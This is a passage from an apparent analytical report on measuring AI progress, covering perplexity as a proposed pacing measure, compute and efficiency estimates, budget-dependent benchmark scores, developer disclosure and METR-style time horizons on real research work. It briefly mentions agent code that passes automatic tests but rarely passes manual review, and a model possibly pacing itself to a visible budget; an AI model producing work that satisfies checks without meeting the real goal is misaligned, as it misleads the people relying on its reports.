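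OpenAI also recommends password protection and canary strings for public benchmarks. A canary string is a unique piece of text included in every file so that developers can find test material and remove it from their training data. This works only if developers search for the string, and the search will miss copies of a task posted without it.

### Perplexity as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that has no tasks to leak. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for tracking how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. A base model is one that hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Pachocki wants developers to share the measure and eventually agree on limits based on it.

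A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token and averaging the negative logarithms gives the log-perplexity:

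$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}).$$

Lower is better, and $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability, a geometric mean, that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
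| Range where Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code. A fixed private text has advantages for a trend line because it needs no human completion times, pass marks or harness, and every token gives a graded result instead of a pass or a fail.

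But text is never fully predictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and OpenAI doesn't know where it is. If the floor is 0.50, the avoidable part of the loss roughly halved between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics model, from 0.49 to 0.26. If the floor is 0.65, it fell to less than a third, from 0.34 to 0.11. The same measurements can therefore give exponentials with very different halving times.

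A tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens, and companies use different ones. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.84. If another model predicts the whole passage equally well but splits it into 1,200 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.70. The second model would seem to have reached Pachocki's next range, even though it predicts no better than the first.

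Dividing by the number of bytes in the text removes this problem, because the text is the same length for everyone:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N L}{B\ln 2},$$

where $B$ is the number of bytes. Microsoft, which suggested this for future comparisons, has reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. That figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same tokeniser and, with OpenAI's permission, the same test text.

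The tokeniser may also affect OpenAI's own series. OpenAI introduced a new tokeniser with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. The new tokeniser generally splits text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the chart would understate progress between GPT-4 and the models that followed.

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. All the models predict the same text, so some of the sampling error cancels when they are compared. The more serious risk is that one company's code isn't typical. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI scaling, has questioned whether the steep improvement in 2026 is an artefact of measurement, since recent models train more on code. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of perplexity on many kinds of text, found that models trained only on web pages did badly on some other sources, and sometimes got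 worse at predicting them as training went on.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested this objection on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov corrected for tokenisers and used web text, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. Results on the three correlated strongly, and the choice between them hardly changed the main finding. This weakens the objection about code but doesn't rule out something peculiar to OpenAI's codebase or models.

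**Progress after pretraining.** Ivanov's main finding is more damaging to perplexity as a single measure of progress. He predicted each model's ECI score from its base model's perplexity and its release date:

$$\text{ECI} = a + bL + c\,t.$$

The coefficient $c$ is the yearly gain among models with equally good base models. Its estimate is 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier as a whole gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (interval 35% to 75%) would have happened at constant perplexity. Nineteen models are a small sample, and Ivanov doesn't know whether the result transfers to closed models.

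OpenAI's own chart suggests that the part perplexity misses can be even larger. Log-perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. METR's time horizon doubled almost six times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which covers most of that period. OpenAI accepts that reasoning at length greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. A perplexity chart would therefore have shown almost no progress in the years when the time-horizon chart rose most dramatically, and then a sharp acceleration in 2026. OpenAI attributes that acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power.

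Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, object that companies could manipulate the measure. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text that contains one. Companies usually have an incentive to inflate their results, but under a limit they would want their perplexity to look high. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be good, though less good than other proposals for slowing development.

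Perplexity is useful as a second line beside a chart of task results because it distinguishes improvements in base models from improvements in later training. Researchers can also make it checkable without a secret test. Ivanov published the code and used text that was too new for the models to have seen. Ivanov could not release the text because of copyright but offers it on request, and anyone can instead collect a similar sample and rerun the comparison.

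## Compute and hardware reporting

OpenAI's perplexity chart shows only dates on its horizontal axis, so it can't separate the contributions of research and computing power to the recent improvement. METR's chart has the same limitation. Over the years it covers, companies used more compute to train models (training compute), got more from each unit of that compute (algorithmic efficiency), and used more compute to run models during tests (inference compute).

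A forecast depends on which of these produced the growth, because one can slow down while the others continue. Training compute multiplied by efficiency gives *effective compute*. Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If compute growth then drops to 2-fold a year, effective compute grows only 6-fold. A score that rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute would continue at $\ln 6/\ln 15$, or 66%, of its former pace. A doubling time of 131 days would become 198 days.

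Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the slowdown would be worse, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. In their model, efficiency $A$ grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where $E$ is the compute spent on experiments, $\lambda$ is how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow in step, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. In the example above, efficiency growth would eventually fall from 3 times a year to 1.6, and the doubling time would become 304 days.

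METR's data can't confirm this, since any two quantities that grew exponentially over the same years will look proportional on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same training methods. In both families, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, and at a similar rate. But most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

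Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model forecasts a month-long horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. These forecasts assume that only compute for experiments limits progress on better methods, which rules out AI systems speeding up the research by themselves.

### What is known about training compute

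Training compute is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI and others estimate it in two main ways. If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training text, the usual approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters used for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Otherwise, an estimate can start from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their maximum speed, the training time, and the share of the maximum speed that they actually reach. For closed models, some or all of these inputs are guesses.

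An error in one compute estimate can noticeably change a growth rate. Fivefold growth each year for three years multiplies compute by 125. If the estimate for the last model could be three times too high or too low, the true growth rate could be anywhere from 3.5-fold to 7.2-fold a year.

The best-known compute estimate for a closed model is in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ FLOP to continue that pattern.

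Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Companies used to spend about 100 times as much on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the post-training that follows. With the new reasoning methods, the same performance needed roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training spending stays at $2 million. OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and it was under pressure from competitors.

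Other frontier models besides GPT-5 also had modest training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, compute for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that most of the best-performing models, including o3, used less than 3 times more compute than GPT-4. METR's horizon for o3 is about 35 times GPT-4's. The compute in the final training run therefore explains little of the rise in horizons over that period, unless small increases in compute have very large effects.

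If experiments are counted, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Whitfill and colleagues also count experiments, which is why they can link compute to horizons even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

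Even the final run is hard to define. If a large model writes training material for a small one, the small model's compute figure may or may not include the compute that went into the large one. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, but there are too few public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 to check that.

### Why efficiency estimates disagree

Efficiency can't be observed directly, so researchers infer it from how much less compute or money a given result takes than before. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that training efficiency grows about 3.5 times a year. Ho and colleagues' estimates, based on their combined capability scores, are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

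Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of running a model that achieves a given score on their benchmarks fell 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and part from competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can host, so sellers can't charge much more than the hardware costs. After they also removed hardware gains of about 30% a year, an efficiency gain of about 3 times a year remained.

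The table shows how much their estimates for GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, depend on these choices. "Best-value" models are those that no earlier model beat on both score and price.

| Models and adjustment | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6 times | 2.2 to 9.6 |
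| Best-value open-weight models, without hardware gains | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| All open-weight models, without hardware gains | 0.85 times | 0.4 to 1.7 |

The value in the last row is below 1, which implies that efficiency got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that many models outside the best-value group were designed for other goals, such as speed. Price declines also varied with performance. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores but only 1.7 for the lowest.

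Estimates also differ in which costs they count. An earlier study found that prices per token fell by a factor of up to 1,000 a year, but a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive per answer because it writes so many tokens. Reasoning methods reduce the pre-training a model needs but make each answer longer, so they look better in a study of training than in a study of use.

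These disagreements affect any explanation of a trend line. The table holds compute growth at fivefold a year and varies only the efficiency gain.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Share of growth due to compute (in logarithms) | Slowdown if compute growth falls to 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 80% | 45% |
| 3 times | 59% | 34% |
| 5 times | 50% | 28% |
| 15 times | 37% | 21% |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by an order of magnitude, so a tenfold range is realistic. The paper models whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research with no extra compute or staff, a case that Whitfill and colleagues exclude. The acceleration continued in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli concludes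 that better data on efficiency at the frontier would do more than any other measurement to settle the question.

### How scores change with the budget

A model can also score higher because the tester lets it spend more. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) controlled for this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by giving every model the same budget. Their benchmark has 68 conjectures, posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends when it has spent $300 or run for 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none.

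A mistake in the budget produced a small curve of score against cost. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 continued to between $545 and $572. Recalculated at the actual prices, the results of that one run were:

| Budget per conjecture | Conjectures settled |
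|---|---|
| $200 | 0 |
| $220 | 1 |
| $250 | 2 |
| $300 | 2 |
| $410 | 3 |
| $545 | 3 |

The official score includes only the two that cost less than $300. The curve is approximate, partly because Astra could see its metered budget and may have adjusted its pace to fit.

Repeated attempts also show that the position of each step depends on luck. Astra settled the cheapest of the three conjectures in all six of its attempts, which cost from $47 to $271. Four of them cost less than $200, a budget at which the curve above shows no successes. Across all its attempts, some with much larger budgets, Astra settled five conjectures for a total of over $220,000, while the official run cost about $20,000. Because the budgets and settings varied, Adamczewski and Bloom don't treat the extra attempts as a score.

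The unit of the budget matters too. If OpenAI halved Astra's prices, $300 would buy twice as many tokens, and the score could rise with no change to the model. A budget in tokens avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes one for a separate set of open problems, with a million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem. But a large model uses more computation per token than a small one, so equal token budgets can involve very different amounts of computation. A budget in hours favours whichever model has the fastest servers.

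Benchmarks can also let the cost vary and publish it beside the score, as ARC Prize does. Gundlach and colleagues cite ARC Prize's report that a high-effort run of OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task. Such a figure shows that a record score was expensive, but it gives only one point on the model's curve of score against cost. If another model scores 5 points less at a tenth of the cost, the two results don't show which model would score higher on an equal budget.

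METR sets token and time limits for each run and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. Later points on its chart can therefore take more compute than earlier ones without readers noticing.

### Progress at a constant price

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how quickly scores would have risen if spending had stayed the same. They fitted the log-odds of a model's score $s$ to the date $t$ and the price $P$ of running the whole benchmark:

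$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha + \beta t + \gamma \ln P.$$

For the best-value models on GPQA-Diamond, $\beta$ was 1.30 a year without the price term and 0.68 with it. The odds of a correct answer therefore grew by a factor of 3.7 a year overall, but only 2.0 at a constant price. On this evidence, about half of the progress coincided with higher spending. Adding the price term lowered $\beta$ less on the other two benchmarks, from 2.6 to 2.2 on competition mathematics and from 1.1 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified.

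Applying the "half" to a frontier trend line would be a mistake. Those lines use only record-setting models, and for the seven record-setters on GPQA-Diamond, $\beta$ was 1.00 with or without the price term. This result doesn't support halving the slope, though seven models are too few to show that spending didn't matter.

The cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even as the price of reaching any fixed score fell. The cost rose because each new record takes so much more inference. If the price per unit of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the previous one.

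### When the hardware matters

For most tasks, the type of chip affects how long an answer takes but not whether it is right. Tasks scored by running speed are an exception. METR's suite includes writing faster code for graphics chips, and a program that misses the pass mark on one chip might meet it on a newer one. If a tester upgrades the machines and keeps the old pass mark, later models gain an advantage. The tester should therefore use the same hardware for the human attempts and the AI runs, or time a reference program on each machine and score only the improvement over it.

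Chips and serving software can also change an answer slightly through rounding. With three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 leaves 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Different systems add numbers in different orders, so the same model can give slightly different probabilities and occasionally choose a different token. In a long task, that token may change the steps that follow. Most of these differences should behave like ordinary noise between runs, which affects the uncertainty interval around the fitted line more than its slope.

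Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run, is more serious because it can lower scores consistently. Faulty hosting of open-weight models can do the same, for example if the host formats prompts incorrectly. Small faults lower scores most on long tasks. Suppose a host garbles one step in 1,000 and every garbled step ruins the attempt. About 99% of 10-step attempts would be free of garbled steps, but only 37% of 1,000-step attempts would be. The fault would barely affect scores on a short quiz, yet it could greatly reduce a measured time horizon. Before a long evaluation, a tester can check for such faults by comparing the host's answers on a few fixed prompts with those from the developer's own software.

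### What developers disclose, and to whom

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main models. Nine of these concern compute, such as the amount used in the final training run, the total including experiments, and the hardware. The companies' average score on these nine was 26%.

| Company | Share of compute items disclosed |
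|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 44% |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 22% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 11% |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0% |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final runs. They were also the only two to report the compute and time needed for a specified task on specified hardware, which would help in estimating inference costs. The models that Epoch AI believes used the most compute came from the most secretive developers, so the gaps are largest for the models needed to fit a frontier trend line. Developers can also become less open over time. AI21 Labs reported $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure for its 2025 model.

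Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep their investment in compute secret because they see it as a competitive advantage. Companies that didn't take part in the index themselves gave different reasons. One said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to other companies. IBM's perfect score shows that disclosure is possible, but IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company with a much larger lead to protect has more to lose by disclosing.

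AI companies are secretive about inference too. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says they have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive mathematical results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 Erdős problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single OpenAI release. Epoch AI lists outside solutions separately from its scores. Without the number of attempts and their cost, nobody can place such results on a curve of score against budget.

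Regulators can get some of the missing information about training. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute and time used for training, with an exemption for some open-weight models. Developers must give this information to the EU's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. They must also notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes $10^{25}$ FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk. These rules help regulators supervise companies but don't give outsiders the data they need to check a trend line.

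Developers could publish enough for that without revealing their methods. Training compute rounded to one significant figure would be enough, because even an error of a third in the last value of a three-year series changes the yearly growth rate by only about 10%. The split between pre-training, post-training and experiments is more sensitive, because rivals could use it to decide where to invest. Developers could share it in confidence with an outside reviewer and publish it after a year or two. A reviewer with such access can separate causes that readers of a public chart can't, as METR did when it found that extra compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration.

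### A minimum compute record

Testers don't need to wait for developers, because they already hold most of the information about inference. They also don't need to repeat a test at every budget. If they save the cumulative cost at which each run succeeded, anyone can work out the approximate score at any smaller budget, as with the Erdős results. Each point on a trend line should come with at least the following:

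| What to record | Who has it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute in FLOP, with a range and method if it is an estimate | Developer, or an outside estimator | Plotting scores against compute instead of dates |
| What that figure includes: post-training, experiments, and other models that wrote training data | Developer | Comparing like with like, as with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 |
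| Tokens used in each run, with input, cached and output tokens separate | Tester | Recalculating costs when prices change |
| Prices on the date of the test, and the total cost | Tester | Comparing models at a constant price |
| Token, money and time limits, and how many runs reached them | Tester | Telling a lack of ability from a lack of budget |
| Cost at the moment of success in each run | Tester | Drawing a curve of score against budget |
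| Number of attempts, including unreported ones | Whoever ran the test | Counting the cost of failures |
| Host, serving software and numerical precision | Tester for open-weight models, developer for closed ones | Finding faulty or reduced-precision versions |
| Chip type for any task scored by speed | Tester | Keeping the pass mark equally hard |

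## Independent replication and access to internal data

Even when a trend line is well documented, someone other than its makers needs to check it. Using METR's open run data, outsiders confirmed that noise in the human task times hardly changes the long-run doubling time, and Nguyen and Fithian found that the conversion from ability to minutes is weak in the middle of the scale. Moss found in the same data that curves with very different forecasts fit the past about equally well. Reanalysis can't go much further, because everyone uses the same data and inherits any mistake in how METR collected it.

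### Running the same test again

Re-running a benchmark can show whether a score depends on who measured it. In 2025 METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions about videos, using the benchmark's official code. The model scored 48.7%, compared with 48.4% on the public leaderboard, a difference of nine questions that chance could easily produce.

Scores for frontier agents can agree nearly as well. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on jobs they do by typing commands into a computer, Anthropic's comparison table lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.9%, and Artificial Analysis got 60% in its own run. These scores correspond to odds of success of 1.38 and 1.5. On a METR-style success curve with a slope of 0.6, that difference would change a time horizon by about 10%, or 19 days of progress if time horizons double every 131 days.

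Agreement this close makes a typing mistake, a broken setup or a large number of undisclosed retries unlikely, since any of these would usually leave a bigger gap. The agreement also suggests that the harness made little difference here, unlike on ARC-AGI-3. However, companies sometimes copy a rival's announced score into their tables instead of running the test themselves, so a reader needs to know where a number came from before counting it as a separate measurement.

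Re-running a test repeats its flaws. A faulty scoring script rejects the same correct solutions whoever runs it, and a model that has memorised an answer will give it to every tester. Re-running the newest model checks only one point on the trend line. To check the slope, outsiders would have to re-run models from both ends of the line, and companies have already withdrawn many of the older ones.

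### The same method in other fields

Testing on new tasks is the only way to tell whether the trend holds for AI generally or only on METR's suite. METR's 2025 study across fields used nine existing benchmarks with public scores for many models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. METR fitted a success curve to each model's scores, kept the record-setting models and drew a flexible line through their time horizons.

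| Field | 50% horizon | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | 4 to 64 times |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Calculated differently, from failures on the road | About 20 months | 1.5 times |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | None | None |

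METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential. This is fairly weak evidence for an exponential trend, since METR warns that each benchmark is noisy on its own and that mild acceleration could also fit the data.

The growth rate replicated only roughly. METR's doubling time of about four months since 2024 is in the middle of the range for mathematics, science and programming, so its task suite isn't an outlier. But that range is two to six months, or growth of 4 to 64 times a year, which is very wide for a forecast. Self-driving is well outside it.

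The level did not carry over. Horizons for computer use were about 50 times shorter than in the leading fields, a gap of 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months per doubling. Poor tools may explain some of this gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark where models work from screenshots, attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying structure instead of relying on a screenshot.

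The human times in this study are also rougher than those in METR's main suite. For a practice version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, METR assumed the slowest question takes five times as long as the fastest. For OSWorld, it divided the length of recorded demonstrations by the human success rate of 72%, so a 10-minute demonstration counts as nearly 14 minutes. METR says the estimated trend is fairly sensitive to how the task lengths are distributed.

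Missing detail in the AI scores can distort the growth rate too. If all of a benchmark's tasks are about the same length, a model's gain in doublings is its gain in log-odds divided by the slope of its success curve:

$$\Delta \log_2 h = \frac{\Delta\,\text{log-odds}}{b}.$$

A rise in score from 50% to 80% is a gain of 1.39 in log-odds. When a benchmark publishes only total scores, METR assumes a slope of 0.6, so this gain makes the horizon five times as long. If the true slope is 1.2, the horizon grows only 2.2-fold. METR saw this error on LiveCodeBench, where it could calculate horizons with and without the assumed slope. The actual slope was much higher than 0.6, so assuming 0.6 made progress look too fast.

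### Where human time stops predicting success

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups are 1 and 45 minutes, its odds of failure rose by only about 15% with each doubling of video length. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis when, for most models, the odds of failure rise by less than 28% per doubling. Extending the curve to 50% success gives a video length of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a very poor measure of what the model can do.

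One possible explanation is that most of a long video is irrelevant to the question. METR tested this on CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed for an answer. The length of those parts had little effect either. Doubling it lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3.

METR suspects that difficulty depends mainly on the number of steps in a task. A longer software job usually has more steps, and each is another chance to fail. But a question about a film may require the viewer to connect two scenes whether the film lasts ten minutes or two hours. Video length is also a poor proxy for how long a person needs to answer, because people can skip through a recording. Actual human times might predict success better, but METR couldn't find any readily available.

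The link between human time and difficulty can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, questions that take people longer were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo but not for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR saw the same weakening on a video benchmark. Once a model does almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, its horizon can no longer be measured, although its score still can. A new study should therefore plot each model's success against human time before calculating any doubling time.

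### How independent the new tasks are

METR ran this study itself, but the tasks and scores mostly came from others. That protects against quirks in its own suite, but the nine benchmarks may share a bias. Nearly all of them consist of tasks that are cheap to run and score, and developers can also train on such tasks. METR adds that people may create benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, so fields with slow progress would be missing. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and these benchmarks test few of the skills either job requires.

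METR has since tried a measure that isn't scaled by human time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 recorded steps, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each further 1% gain.

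Each AI model could spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Newer models did better on unfamiliar work, which supports the direction of METR's main chart. But the test can't confirm a growth rate, because a quantity that starts at zero has no doubling time and the human cost is very uncertain.

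### Agents on real research tasks

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes ordinary work hard. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that goals can change during real work and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR reported an early sign of this gap in 2025, when an agent's code for a small set of real software tasks often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

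OpenAI's November 2026 data cover far more of this kind of work. OpenAI reports separate success rates for two ranges of task length, which is enough to estimate a rough time horizon. The calculation below places each success rate at the geometric midpoint of its range, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, and draws the type of curve METR uses through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
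| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every 153 days, but the 80% horizon barely grew. METR's estimate of the 50% doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, so the pace on real work is compatible with the pace on METR's benchmark. The 50% horizon itself is much shorter on real work than on the benchmark, where METR had already measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

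The 80% figures, however, are sensitive to small changes in the data, because both are far shorter than any task measured. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would rise only to 141 minutes, but the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 28. A worse result on long tasks makes the curve steeper, so it predicts better results on short ones. Growth in the 80% horizon would then look strong.

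Changes in the work that people delegate could also account for some of the improvement. Suppose an organisation gave its agents only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs (79% success at OpenAI) and writing code to serve models (25%), and monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half. The overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% even if the agents got no better at either. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives a broader breakdown for August to October, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. To separate progress from changes in the mix of tasks, readers would need these rates for each month and the number of tasks of each kind and length.

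The two reports also define success differently. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). The Rundown AI notes that the report's success charts left out uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. November's headline figure counts work that agents finished on their own, so plotting both reports on one trend line would require rescoring at least one of them.

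OpenAI's other activity measures are even less useful for checking a capability trend. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per active researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI's researchers also had more compute by then, which would have increased the number of experiments even if the agents hadn't improved.

### Naam's comparison and the objections to it

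Ramez Naam uses the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that extrapolations from benchmarks are badly wrong. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* converts ECI scores into METR-style horizons and gets 26.7 hours at 80% success for the frontier on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which makes those horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. The rough calculation above gave 16 minutes for OpenAI, so his 12 minutes is plausible given the published success rates.

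Those ratios overstate the gap for any one model, because they compare the frontier with the models staff were using. When Naam matches the models, the ratio falls to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. A factor of 33 is still five doublings, or about 22 months at METR's 131-day doubling time.

Naam replies to three objections, each with some force. One is that the ECI may not be the right starting point. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would normally correspond to a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, but no task in the suite behind METR's January estimates is longer than 30 hours. The number Naam compares with real work is therefore an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. His argument weakens forecasts built on such conversions more than it weakens the horizons METR published before its suite ran out of hard tasks.

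Another objection is that some tasks are impossible, because researchers sometimes ask for something that can't work or leave out information the agent needs. If 15% of requests are like this, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, this makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter. METR repairs or removes impossible tasks when it finds them, so its suite should have fewer. But unclear instructions are part of real work, so anyone estimating how much office work an agent can take over shouldn't simply remove those cases.

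The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't test this.

Estimates of human time are also hard to compare, because METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their systems well, a two-hour task on its scale could be a 10-to-36-hour task on METR's. This difference, together with some impossible tasks, could explain the whole matched gap. But that depends on whose time OpenAI estimated and how many requests were impossible, and the published success rates don't include either.

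Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which a constant difference of this kind wouldn't explain. That claim rests on the 80% horizon, which shifts a lot with small changes in the success rates. On present evidence, the benchmark's level clearly does not apply to OpenAI's work. Its growth rate may apply at 50% success, but that remains doubtful at 80%. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing success rates for tasks shorter than an hour, where the 80% horizon falls.

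### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

OpenAI measured its own agents, while Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, mainly to find out whether its models had begun to improve faster and whether AI was the cause. The most important public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI).

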